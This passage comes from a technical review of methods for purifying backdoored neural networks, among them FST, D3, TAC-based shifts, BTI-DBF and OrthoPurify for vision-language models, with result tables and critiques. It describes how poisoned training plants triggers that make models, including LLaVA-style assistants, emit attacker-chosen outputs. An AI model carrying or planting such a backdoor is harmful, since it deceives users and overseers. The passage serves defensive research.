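| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 40.69 | 52.58 | 6.18 |
| Swin Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Swin Transformer, Tiny-ImageNet | 2023 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2026 | 30.35 | 5.94 | 0.96 |
| Swin Transformer, Tiny-ImageNet | 2026 | 28.35 | 7.23 | 1.34 |

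(For FE-tuning on CIFAR-100, the 2023 table prints an average of 32.56. The nine results above it average 0.33, so the decimal point is in the wrong place.)

On the ResNets, the penalty makes a large difference. The 2023 results for ResNet-18 agree with the later ones. FT-init left the blended attack designed to suppress separation working on nearly half of the triggered images, far more than FST did. On ResNet-50, FST's ASR was on average 32 points lower than FT-init's, while its clean accuracy was only 0.47 points lower. The loss of accuracy was larger for some attacks. Against SIG at a 1% poisoning rate, FST cut the ASR to 3.56%, compared with 90.14% for FT-init, but its clean accuracy was 89.03%, compared with 92.53%.

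The likely reason is that tuning changes the random head. If triggered images are still entangled with the target class, a new head trained on clean images will learn to assign the shared features to that class, which restores the backdoor. The penalty discourages this. Min and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GTSRB, where the ASR of FT-init rose gradually during tuning while that of FST stayed low. But the ASR of FE-tuning also rose gradually, even though its head is fixed, so the extractor must also be able to restore the backdoor by fitting old features to the new head.

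With the pre-trained Swin Transformer on CIFAR-100, the penalty added almost nothing. The difference between attack success rates of 0.38% and 0.34% is about four of the 9,900 test images outside the target class, and both rates are close to what ordinary misclassification would produce. Clean accuracy, which was 85.44% before purification, was slightly higher with FT-init, which lacks the penalty, than with the penalty (80.25% against 80.01%). FE-tuning removed the backdoors just as well but reduced clean accuracy to 72.26%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the frozen random head, which restricts the features the extractor can use. On Tiny-ImageNet the penalty helped, but FT-init had already removed nearly all of the backdoor.

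Min and colleagues attribute the success of FT-init to the larger model and dataset. The training schedules suggest another explanation, which is that a backdoor may be easier to overwrite if it was added to a pre-trained feature extractor in a few epochs at a low learning rate. To plant the backdoor in ResNet-18, they trained the model from scratch for 100 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1. FT-init then used 0.01, a tenth of that rate. The Swin Transformer was pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and they planted its backdoor in only 10 epochs at a rate of 0.001. FT-init then used 0.005, five times that rate.

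FT-init still left a lower average ASR than a sharpness-aware form of fine-tuning that kept the original head, which left 66.24% on the same CIFAR-100 models. But that method also used a lower learning rate of 0.001, so the comparison does not show whether the new head or the higher learning rate made the difference. Running FT-init on the Swin Transformer at several learning rates would show which one did.

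Wang and colleagues got the opposite result in their 2026 test. On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-init left a Swin Transformer with an average ASR of 28.35% and a high of 52.84% for Blended, while FST left 1.34% on average. They used 2% of the training data for tuning and Min and colleagues used 5%, which could explain part of the gap, as could a difference in the methods. Wang and colleagues say in their appendix that FT-init retrains only the last layer, but in their main text that it tunes the whole network. FE-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than 5 points in their test, compared with nearly 14 in 2023, which also suggests that the two groups may not have run the same procedures.

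It is therefore still unclear whether a pre-trained transformer needs the penalty. A defender can reasonably include it anyway, since it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.24 points on CIFAR-100 in the 2023 test and just under 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet in the 2026 test.

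## Distance from the original weights

The FST penalty uses the original head as a proxy for the trigger's features. Wei and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty without any theory of features in Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), published in 2025. D3 moves a model as far as possible from its backdoored weights while keeping the loss on clean images low.

### Going past the end of fine-tuning

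D3 grew out of an experiment along a straight line. Wei and colleagues took a backdoored model with weights θ_init, fine-tuned it on clean images to get weights θ_ft, and then tested the models at

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init)

for values of t from 0 to 2. The backdoored model is at t = 0 and the fine-tuned one at t = 1. At t = 2 the weights have moved twice as far in the same direction, to a point that training never visited. The experiment covered BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. The fine-tuning used all the clean images available, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

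They measured two losses at each point. The clean loss is the average cross-entropy on clean images. The backdoor loss is the average cross-entropy on triggered images, with the target class counted as the correct answer. This loss is low when the attack works, so the defender wants it to be high.

For every attack except BadNets, the clean loss fell steadily between t = 0 and t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the ASR dropped, with little increase in the clean loss. Wei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gets stuck in a "backdoor region" around the original weights, and that moving further from those weights would get the model out of it.

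The flat stretch may make fine-tuning look less effective than it was, because cross-entropy barely changes while a model is confident. Suppose there are only two classes, and the target class leads the true class by 8 points on triggered images at t = 0. If the lead shrinks by 6 points for each unit of t, the backdoor loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is 0.0003 at t = 0, 0.13 at t = 1 and 4.02 at t = 2. The plotted loss looks flat and then rises suddenly, even though the lead shrinks at a constant rate and is three quarters gone by t = 1. Fine-tuning might therefore have been weakening the backdoor steadily but stopped too early.

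Whether fine-tuning gets stuck also seems to depend on how it is run. In Wei and colleagues' comparison of defences, fine-tuning on only 2,500 images cut the ASR of the Input-aware attack from 98.26% to 1.72%, so the backdoor loss can't have stayed flat.

The experiment also moved the weights in only one direction, the one found by fine-tuning on clean images. It had no control that moved them the same distance in a random direction, so the result supports moving further in the fine-tuning direction but doesn't show that distance alone removes backdoors.

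### Why only one loss rises

Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a loss near a point by its slope and curvature there. Write u for the step θ_ft − θ_init, g for the gradient of the loss at θ_init and H for its matrix of second derivatives. Then

L(θ_init + t·u) ≈ L(θ_init) + t·gᵀu + (t²/2)·uᵀHu.

If the backdoored weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, the gradient g is zero there and the curvature uᵀHu along any direction u cannot be negative, where H is the Hessian. The backdoor loss should then grow roughly with t², where t is the distance moved from those weights along u.

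The trouble is that the same argument applies to the clean loss. The attacker's training minimised a mixture of the two losses, roughly (1 − p)L_clean + p·L_backdoor, where p is the poisoning rate. At a minimum of the mixture,

(1 − p)·g_clean + p·g_backdoor = 0.

If g_backdoor is zero, as Wei and colleagues assume, then g_clean must be zero too, because a network that fits its clean training images well is also close to a minimum of the clean loss. The expansion therefore predicts that both losses will rise with t². Only the backdoor loss rose, so uᵀHu would have to be much larger for the backdoor loss than for the clean loss, and the argument does not establish this. The difference probably arises because fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction u that lowers the clean loss, which does not depend on the starting point being a minimum of the backdoor loss.

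The expansion fits the measurements poorly in two other ways. The clean loss fell at first, so the starting point was not an exact minimum of the clean loss on those images. Also, a loss that grows with t² rises a quarter as much by t = 1 as by t = 2. If the backdoor loss rose by 2 by t = 2, it should have risen by 0.5 at the fine-tuned model, but Wei and colleagues report a flat line there.

At a local minimum, uᵀHu can also be zero, in which case the backdoor loss does not grow to second order. Wei and colleagues offer the expansion only as "conceptual understanding" and leave a rigorous analysis to later work, but the method does not depend on the expansion.

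### The objective and its restrictions

In its ideal form, D3 solves a constrained problem:

maximise d(θ, θ_init) subject to average clean loss ≤ ε.

Here d is a distance between sets of weights and ε is the highest clean loss the defender will accept on the clean tuning set. Wei and colleagues turn this into a problem they can solve by ordinary training:

minimise −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ·max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε), subject to ‖θ_s‖ = ‖θ_init,s‖.

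D3 measures distance over selected weights, marked by the subscript s. The main tests use the linear layers' weights, with λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between individual weights.

Checking the constraint exactly would require repeatedly computing the loss over the whole tuning set, so a penalty replaces the constraint. The penalty is zero when the clean loss is at or below ε and rises in proportion to any excess. With λ = 10, moving one unit further from the original weights offsets the penalty for up to 0.1 of extra clean loss above ε.

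To limit overfitting, D3 rewards distance from the original weights in only a few layers, though it still trains the other layers on the clean loss. Plain fine-tuning stays close to the original weights and so keeps most of what the model learned from the full training set. A model that moves far from them while training on 2,500 images can lose that knowledge and fit only those images. Wei and colleagues chose the linear layers because every architecture they tested has them.

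The norm constraint prevents the weights from moving away from their original values just by growing. In the toy street-sign network, the head weights are (1, 0, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1, 4) for "speed limit". Doubling them moves the head by √18, about 4.24, but it also doubles every score. A stop sign with the sticker goes from 3 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit" to 6 and 10. Every image keeps its class, so the backdoor still works.

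As Wei and colleagues describe it, each training step takes a batch of clean images, computes the distance and the clean loss, updates the weights by gradient descent on the objective, and rescales the selected weights to their original norm. When the batch's clean loss is below ε (0.1), the only gradient comes from the distance, so only the head changes. The extractor starts to change once the changes to the head have pushed the clean loss above ε.

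### How ε and λ affect the result

Wei and colleagues explain ε by saying that a cross-entropy below ε implies an accuracy above e^(−ε), or about 90% for ε = 0.1. This is wrong, because e^(−ε) is a lower bound on the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the true classes, not on accuracy. A misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 therefore allows up to 14% of the images to be misclassified, and a loss of 0.5 allows up to 72%. The actual error rate is usually well below these limits, but the defender should measure accuracy on images held back from tuning rather than infer it from ε.

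ε made little difference when Wei and colleagues varied it from 0 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all at a 10% poisoning rate. The average ASR fell from 0.84% to 0.18% and the average clean accuracy from 92.29% to 91.88%. D3 removed all three backdoors even at ε = 0, where the penalty becomes the ordinary clean loss and never switches off.

The choice of λ mattered much more, as their results for the same three attacks show:

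| λ | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | ASR for Blended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.02 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 92.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 92.40 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 30 | 92.42 | 2.27 | 4.28 |
| 40 | 92.49 | 9.40 | 23.36 |

Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased clean accuracy by 0.37 points but left the Blended trigger working on almost a quarter of the images. A defender sees only the accuracy, by which λ = 40 looks best. It is safer to choose the smallest λ that keeps accuracy above a preset floor, the counterpart of the rule for choosing α in FST. Wei and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 for simple tasks with strong models, and from 10 to 100 for complex tasks with weaker ones. These ranges are wide, given how much the results changed between λ = 30 and λ = 40.

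D3 also worked without real tuning images. Wei and colleagues replaced the 2,500 real images with 2,500 from CIFAR-5m, a set of CIFAR-10-like images generated by a diffusion model. The ASR was 1.11% for BadNets, 0.20% for Blended and 0.04% for WaNet, and clean accuracy was at most 0.46 points lower than with real images. This partly answers the objection that defenders rarely have clean training data. But they would still need a generator that produces good, reliably labelled images of the right classes, and one may not exist for a specialised task.

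### Which layer to move

The choice of layer affected accuracy but hardly affected backdoor removal. Wei and colleagues applied the distance term to one layer at a time, trying ten of the 18 layers in PreAct-ResNet18 against six attacks. They report that D3 worked with every layer they tried. Accuracy was highest when they used one of the last three layers and lowest when they used a middle layer.

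Moving the first layer away from its original weights also removed the backdoors, which the idea behind FST doesn't easily explain. That layer's 1,728 weights combine the colours of neighbouring pixels, and none of them belongs to a class, so they cannot serve as a proxy for the trigger's features as the head supposedly does. A simpler explanation, which fits all ten layers, is that pushing any layer away from its old weights damages the whole network's behaviour, and training on clean images then repairs only the part that clean images use, leaving the backdoor broken.

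Wei and colleagues also replaced the Frobenius norm with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences, and with the nuclear norm, which adds up the singular values of the matrix of differences. Across six attacks, the highest ASR with any of the three norms was 4.44%, for Blended with the L1 norm. The L1 norm also gave slightly lower accuracy. The researchers attribute this to its larger values, which give distance more weight relative to the clean loss, much as a smaller λ would.

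### How D3 relates to FST

Lowering the penalty in FST also moves the head away from its original weights, because the squared distance between two heads of the same norm C is 2C² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩. In the two-weight example, where C = 1, one step lowered the inner product from 0.60 to 0.53 and so raised the squared distance from 0.80 to 0.94.

Wei and colleagues describe FST as a special case of their framework in which ε = 0, the selected weights are the head, and the distance is the negative inner product. The objective is then ⟨w, w_ori⟩ + λL_clean. Dividing by λ gives FST's objective with α = 1/λ, so the α of 0.2 that Min and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 corresponds to λ = 5. The methods still differ in three ways as their designers ran them.

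**The starting head.** FST begins with a random head and D3 with the original one. This matters because the two penalties push with different strength at different angles. Let φ be the angle between the current head and the original. Only the part of the push that turns the head survives the rescaling to norm C, and its size is

- αC·sin φ for the inner product in FST;
- cos(φ/2) for the distance in D3.

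Near the original head, where φ is close to zero, the push in FST almost vanishes while that in D3 is at its strongest. If FST kept the original head, its penalty would barely move it at first. A random head avoids this. The last layer of PreAct-ResNet18 has 5,120 weights, and two unrelated lists of that length are nearly at right angles, where sin φ is at its maximum. (Exactly at the original head the distance in D3 has no preferred direction either, so the clean loss has to make the first move. The distance term then pushes the head further the same way, much like the path experiment.)

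FST keeps lowering the clean loss throughout, while D3 stops lowering it once it reaches ε. This is probably the least important difference between the two methods, since D3 also worked at ε = 0.

D3 uses the distance itself, not its square. While the clean loss is above ε, D3 therefore balances distance against clean loss as FST would with α = 1/(λd), where d is the head's current distance from its original weights. With λ = 10, the equivalent α is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 2. In FST, α stays the same however far the head has moved.

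Starting far from the original weights does not guarantee that tuning will remove the backdoor. FT-init starts with a random head at a right angle to the original, which puts it √2·C away, or 71% of the greatest possible distance, 2C. At low poisoning rates, FT-init still often left the backdoor working, though the head may have turned back toward the original during tuning.

### Distant weights with an identical backdoor

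A stronger objection comes from the symmetries of neural networks. The reordered toy network in the discussion of FST was one example. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general form for a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Replace W₁ with PW₁, which reorders the hidden units, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, which reorders the weights that read them. Then

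W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

so the output is the same for every input x, with or without a trigger.

In the toy network, the reordering cut the head's inner product with the original head from 18 to 4. The squared distance between them is therefore 2 × 18 − 2 × 4 = 28, so the head has moved 5.29 out of a possible 8.49. This is a large improvement under D3's objective and does not raise the clean loss, but the backdoor is intact.

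Fine-tuning the reordered copy would work no better than fine-tuning the original. Plain gradient descent treats all units alike, so on the same batches it makes the same changes to corresponding units in both networks and produces the same function, however far apart their weights are.

Training in small steps might never find such a reordering, since it would have to exchange whole units at once, but it could follow a second symmetry, which is continuous. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* notes that the common activation function ReLU, σ(x) = max(0, x), satisfies σ(ax) = aσ(x) for any positive a. The extractor can therefore multiply a feature by a while the head divides that feature's weights by a, and the output stays the same.

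Suppose the toy extractor makes the sticker feature four times as large and shrinks the other two features by a factor of 2.92. The head becomes roughly (2.92, 0, 0) and (0, 2.92, 1), which has the same norm as before and lies 4.04 from the original. The stickered stop sign still scores 3 and 5. The network could make this change gradually without changing the clean loss or the backdoor loss at any point. This is also an example of a direction with zero curvature, which the Taylor argument overlooks. However, rescaling always keeps the head within 90 degrees of the original, because it doesn't change the sign of any weight and so the inner product of the two heads stays positive.

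Distance is therefore not sufficient to remove a backdoor, and the case for D3 depends on which weights training reaches. Training can be expected to avoid these symmetric copies, because keeping the backdoor while the head moves would require the extractor to compensate exactly for the head's changes. Training on clean images forces this compensation for the features those images use. But in the toy network, the sticker feature is zero on all clean images, so if the distance term shrinks the sticker's weight, no gradient pushes the extractor to enlarge the feature, and training repairs the clean function without repairing the backdoor. This protection is weaker where the sticker raises a feature that clean images also use.

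### What training finds between two copies

Peng and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a real network. They took a PreAct-ResNet18 with an SSBA backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate and made a reordered copy, choosing the order that put its features as far as possible from the original's. They then joined the two models with a curve,

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

where θ_A is the original and θ_B the copy. Both ends stay fixed, and training on clean images adjusts only θ_M, which bends the curve.

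The backdoor loss was low at both ends of the curve and high in the middle, so the copy at the far end has the full backdoor, while models partway along the curve, which are presumably closer to the original, have largely lost it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance alone makes a model safe.

A comparison with an older method, mode connectivity repair, more strongly suggests that distance helps. Mode connectivity repair joins the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned version of itself, again by training a curve on clean images. The two ends are close together, and the backdoor loss stayed low along the whole curve. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the method reduced the ASR of this SSBA model only from 94.91% to 92.06%. Training on clean images therefore found models without the backdoor only when the ends were far apart. A distant end point seems to force the training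 to rebuild the network's function between the ends, and clean images rebuild only its behaviour on clean inputs.

The rebuilding was incomplete, because the clean loss rose along with the backdoor loss in the middle of the curve. Peng and colleagues' defence, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, therefore adds a second stage, which takes a model from the first curve, reorders its units to match the original model as closely as possible, and trains a second curve between the two. A model on this second curve keeps a high backdoor loss but has a much lower clean loss. One round did not remove the backdoor, so they repeated both stages three times. The attack success rate fell to 2.18%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.27% to 89.43%.

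Peng and colleagues' theory has the same gap as the Taylor argument for D3. They prove that reordering the copy raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve, but the loss itself need not rise. They also acknowledge that the bound rises for both clean and triggered images. In both methods, the difference between the loss on clean images and the loss on triggered ones comes only from training on clean images.

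Wei and colleagues show that D3 changed the head's weights much more than plain fine-tuning did, and that triggered images returned to the clusters of their true classes in a t-SNE plot. Neither result shows that the extra distance removed the backdoor. A fairer measure would be the distance after the purified model's units are reordered to match the original's. D3 starts from the original weights and takes small steps, so reordering probably accounts for little of its distance, but rescaling could account for more.

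Wei and colleagues also suggest identifying the weights related to the backdoor and measuring distance over only those, which might remove the trigger with less loss of clean accuracy. To identify those weights, a defender would need some estimate of what the trigger does inside the network.

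## Estimating and removing the trigger's effect inside the network

FST and D3 push weights away from their old values without identifying which ones the trigger depends on. A defender can instead estimate the trigger's effect inside the network and undo only that effect. This should reduce clean accuracy less if the estimate is good, but a bad estimate may lead the defender to repair a part of the network that the trigger doesn't depend on.

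### Trigger-activated change

The usual measure of a trigger's effect is the trigger-activated change, or TAC. Write a(x) for the activation of one unit on image x. Then

TAC(x) = a(T(x)) − a(x),

the unit's activation with the trigger minus its activation on the same image without it. Averaging over many images gives one number per unit. In the toy street-sign network, the sticker changes a stop sign's features from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1), so the TAC of the three features is (0, 0, 1).

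A defender who knew the TAC could predict the model's outputs on triggered images by adding it to the features of clean images and applying the head. But computing the TAC requires T(x), which the defender does not have. Several pruning methods therefore approximate it with quantities computed from clean data or the weights alone.

### The smallest shift into a class

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate TAC at the output of the feature extractor. They reason that attackers keep their triggers faint, so the change in the features should be small, yet it has to be large enough to send an image to the target class. So they compute the smallest single shift s_k that would send every clean image to class k:

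minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(φ(θ; x_i) + s_k) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image x_i.

The left side of the constraint is class k's lead over class j after the shift. The objective is a squared length and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably.

With ten classes and 2,500 images, there are 22,500 constraints. But the shift is the same for all images, so only the worst image matters for each rival class. Let m_j be the largest deficit that class k has to make up against class j on any clean image, the maximum over i of −(w_k − w_j)ᵀφ(θ; x_i). The constraints then shrink to nine:

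(w_k − w_j)ᵀs_k ≥ m_j.

Suppose there is only one rival class, with w_k − w_j = (3, 4) and a worst margin m of 10. The shortest shift that satisfies the constraint points along (3, 4) and is s = (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which has norm 2. If the worst margin were 25, the shift would be (3, 4), with norm 5. The shift is shorter for a class whose boundary lies closer to the clean images.

With several rivals, Iwahana and colleagues solve the dual problem, which has one unknown λ_j per rival class. Let V_k be the matrix whose rows are the differences w_k − w_j, and let m be the list of the m_j. The dual is

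maximise λᵀm − ½‖V_kᵀλ‖² subject to λ ≥ 0,

and the shift is s_k = V_kᵀλ. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this means finding 9 numbers instead of 512. In the one-constraint example, the dual objective is 10λ − 12.5λ², which peaks at λ = 0.4 and gives (1.2, 1.6) again.

A solution is guaranteed if there are fewer rival classes than features and the rows of V_k are linearly independent, because some shift then satisfies every constraint with equality. A ResNet-18 with 512 features and 1,000 classes cannot meet this condition, though a solution might still exist. The constraints also omit the head's biases, which are constants added to each class score. Where the biases differ, s_k can stop short of the true boundary or go past it. Including b_k − b_j in each constraint would fix this.

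### Finding the target class

The defender computes a shift for every class but needs only the target class's shift. Iwahana and colleagues expect backdoor training to pull the target class's boundary toward the clean images of other classes, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. They convert the shifts' norms to standard scores, z_k = (‖s_k‖ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms over the classes, and flag any class whose score is below a threshold.

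This worked for all six attacks tested on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. On Tiny-ImageNet, the target class scored −4.18 or lower, but a class in a clean model scored −2.45. The thresholds were therefore −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet. To choose a threshold for a new dataset, a defender would need clean models of the same kind.

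Using standard scores also limits the method. Among C classes, no score can be below −√(C − 1), so a method that flags only scores below −2 can never flag a class in a model with five or fewer classes. If two of ten classes had equally short shifts and the other eight had longer shifts of equal length, the two with short shifts would score exactly −2 and would not be flagged. Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

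### Training the model to withstand the shift

Once the defender has the target class p, fine-tuning minimises the average over the clean tuning set of

L(wᵀφ(θ; x) + b, y) + β·L(wᵀ(φ(θ; x) + s_p) + b, y).

The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the model for giving the wrong label after the shift toward the target class.

In the toy network, this can succeed where linear probing fails. The difference between the "speed limit" and "stop" weights is (−1, 1, 4), and a clean stop sign is 2 points short of being classified as "speed limit". The smallest shift that closes this gap is (2/18) × (−1, 1, 4), or about (−0.11, 0.11, 0.44), which points mostly along the sticker's feature. That feature is zero on every clean image but 0.44 after the shift, so the loss now has a gradient with respect to the sticker's weight of 4, and training lowers that weight.

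But the estimate is smaller than the sticker's real effect. It moves the lead of "speed limit" by 2 points, just enough for a tie, while the real sticker moves it by 4. Even a faint trigger can change an image's features a lot, because the attacker trained the network to respond strongly to it. In a real model, the worst of thousands of clean images sets the length of the shift, which gives the defender some margin.

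The estimate is also always a combination of differences between the head's weight vectors for different classes, so with ten classes it lies in a nine-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional feature space. This is enough to describe the trigger's effect on the original head's predictions, since the predicted class depends only on the features' components in that subspace. But fine-tuning changes the head, which may then respond to parts of the trigger's effect that the estimate left out.

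### Results and failures

Iwahana and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-aware, Trojan and LIRA. Trojan stamps a small picture on the image, and LIRA learns an invisible trigger. The poisoning rate was 10%, and the clean tuning set was 5% of the training data. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

| Network and data | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
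| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | none | 93.73 | 99.71 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FST | 93.44 | 39.93 | 79.75 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | quadratic programme | 92.24 | 2.43 | 97.90 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | none | 92.20 | 99.54 | – |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | FST | 91.59 | 21.46 | 88.74 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | quadratic programme | 89.40 | 1.73 | 97.51 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | none | 94.23 | 98.95 | – |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | FST | 89.68 | 35.53 | 79.44 |
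| ResNet-18, GTSRB | quadratic programme | 93.94 | 2.39 | 98.00 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the quadratic-programme method cut the average ASR from 99.82% to 0.41%, and clean accuracy fell from 62.16% to 58.88%.

The measured gap to FST is probably larger than the true one. In the 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, FST left the BadNets trigger working on 100% of images, with almost no change in clean accuracy. At the same poisoning rate, Min and colleagues had removed BadNets from a ResNet-18 with linear probing alone. The BadNets trigger in the 2025 tests, a picture of a sunflower, may be harder to remove, or the FST settings taken from the 2023 paper may not suit these models.

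The method did well against other defences, but sharpness-aware fine-tuning had a higher average DER on CIFAR-10 (98.41) and an adversarial unlearning method had a higher one on GTSRB (98.62). The paper nevertheless describes its own GTSRB result as substantially better than those of competing defences.

BadNets was the hardest backdoor to remove on CIFAR-10, with a remaining ASR of 10.88%. More clean data raised the ASR, from 3.53% with a 1% tuning set to 14.18% with a 10% set. On GTSRB, a 1% tuning set removed every backdoor but reduced average clean accuracy to 70.17%. Iwahana and colleagues set β to 2.0 for GTSRB because the ASR of some attacks did not fall at lower values, but a real defender could not have measured the ASR.

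In one ablation, Iwahana and colleagues replaced the target class's shift with that of a random class at each training step. The average ASR was still only 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 3.94% on Tiny-ImageNet, which raises doubts about why the method works. They suggest that the random choice sometimes lands on the target class, but on Tiny-ImageNet this happens in about one step in 200. It seems more likely that training a model to withstand shifts toward any class removes much of the backdoor, whether or not the shift resembles the trigger's. Knowing the target class mainly helped preserve accuracy, which was 58.88% on Tiny-ImageNet with the right shift and 53.81% with random ones. The random version also left two backdoors partly working, with an ASR of 17.26% for Blended on GTSRB and 20.23% for Input-aware on Tiny-ImageNet.

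### Separating the clean features first

Another way to estimate the trigger's effect is to produce images that set off the backdoor, which researchers call trigger inversion. Older inversion methods search for a trigger separately for each possible target class. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoid this search. Their method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the features that clean images use and attributes the rest to the trigger. It has three steps:

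1. Learn a mask m with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Training minimises L(φ(x)⊙m, y) − L(φ(x)⊙(1 − m), y) over the clean tuning set, where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry and L is the loss after the head. The features that the mask keeps should give correct labels, and the remaining features should give wrong ones.
2. Train a generator network G that alters each clean image slightly. It minimises ‖(φ(x) − φ(G(x)))⊙m‖ − ‖(φ(x) − φ(G(x)))⊙(1 − m)‖, with a limit on ‖x − G(x)‖. The clean features should stay the same while the others change as much as possible.
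3. Fine-tune the model on both x and G(x) with the correct label for each, plus a penalty on the distance between their features.

The defender can alternate between the second and third steps, so that the generator looks for whatever remains of the backdoor. (Min and colleagues later used images from BTI-DBF in their Path-Aware Minimization.)

The result depends on the mask, and clean images may not reveal much about which features belong to the trigger. In the toy network, the sticker's feature is zero on all clean images, so its mask value affects neither loss and could be anything.

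*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting backdoors by adding noise to neurons, describes a more general flaw. The objective favours a mask full of ones, which keeps all the features for the first loss and leaves none for the second, where the model can only guess. For a BadNets model, the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The left-out features gave a loss of 2.17 on clean images, close to the ln 10 ≈ 2.30 of a blind guess among ten classes.

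Xu, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the mask, which reduced the sum to 2,259. The left-out features gave a loss of 0.26, against 0.21 for the kept ones, so both groups classified clean images well and the mask had not isolated the trigger. The penalty still improved detection. The original BTI-DBF flagged 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 Blended models as backdoored, while the corrected version flagged 18 and 20.

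The same tests measured how well the original method removes backdoors from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are attack success rates in percent. The Bpp attack's trigger reduces the number of colours in the image.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41 | 87.81 | 13.12 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 1.10 | 4.89 |
| Input-aware | 97.88 | 0.46 | 1.59 |
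| Bpp | 99.93 | 4.46 | 2.73 |

BTI-DBF clearly beat plain fine-tuning only on BadNets, and its average clean accuracy was lower, at 90.71% against 93.40%. Its failure on Blended fits the detection results, since a generator that works from a useless mask can't be expected to find the trigger.

### Removing directions from the weights

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the trigger's effect on the weights instead of the features. Its method, OrthoPurify, is for models that answer questions about images or caption them. The attacker fine-tunes such a model to output a chosen phrase when the image contains the trigger. The ASR is the share of triggered images for which the output contains that phrase. In the main tests, the attacker changes only the adapter, a small network that passes image features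 to the language model.

The defender needs the public pre-trained weights W_pre from before the attacker's fine-tuning. The procedure then runs as follows for each weight matrix in the adapter:

1. Compute the suspect model's update, ΔW_bd = W_bd − W_pre.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained adapter on 64 clean examples for eight gradient steps. This "pseudo-benign" copy gives a second update, ΔW_pb.
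3. Apply singular value decomposition to both updates. It breaks a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Keep the ten strongest input directions of each update as the columns of V_bd and V_pb.
4. Decompose the product V_bdᵀV_pb = P·diag(cos γ₁, …, cos γ₁₀)·Qᵀ. The angles γ compare the two sets of directions. An angle near 0° marks a direction that both updates share, and one near 90° marks a direction almost absent from the clean update.
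5. Collect the suspect model's directions with angles above 50° in a matrix D and set W = W_bd − ΔW_bd·D·Dᵀ.

If a row of the update is (0.3, 0.4) and the suspect direction is (0, 1), the last step changes the row to (0.3, 0). The layer goes back to its pre-trained weights for inputs along a suspect direction and keeps the rest of the fine-tuning.

The copy needs so little training because the main directions of an update settle long before the model performs the task well. The suspect directions that Yang and colleagues found with the copy after two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those they found using a fully trained clean model.

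OrthoPurify was tested against six attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, each on captioning and question answering. Attack success rates were between 81.64% and 100% before purification, and OrthoPurify reduced them to 0% in all 24 cases, with 512 test images per case. Performance on clean images usually changed little or improved, but in one case LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39.

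Yang and colleagues also compared the drawbacks of several defences against BadNets on LLaVA captioning. Adversarial neuron pruning and channel Lipschitzness pruning were designed for image classifiers.

| Method | Clean examples | Retrains the suspect model | ASR after (%) | GPU time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 1,000 | yes | 98.44 | 1,521 |
| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | yes | 0.59 | 1,766 |
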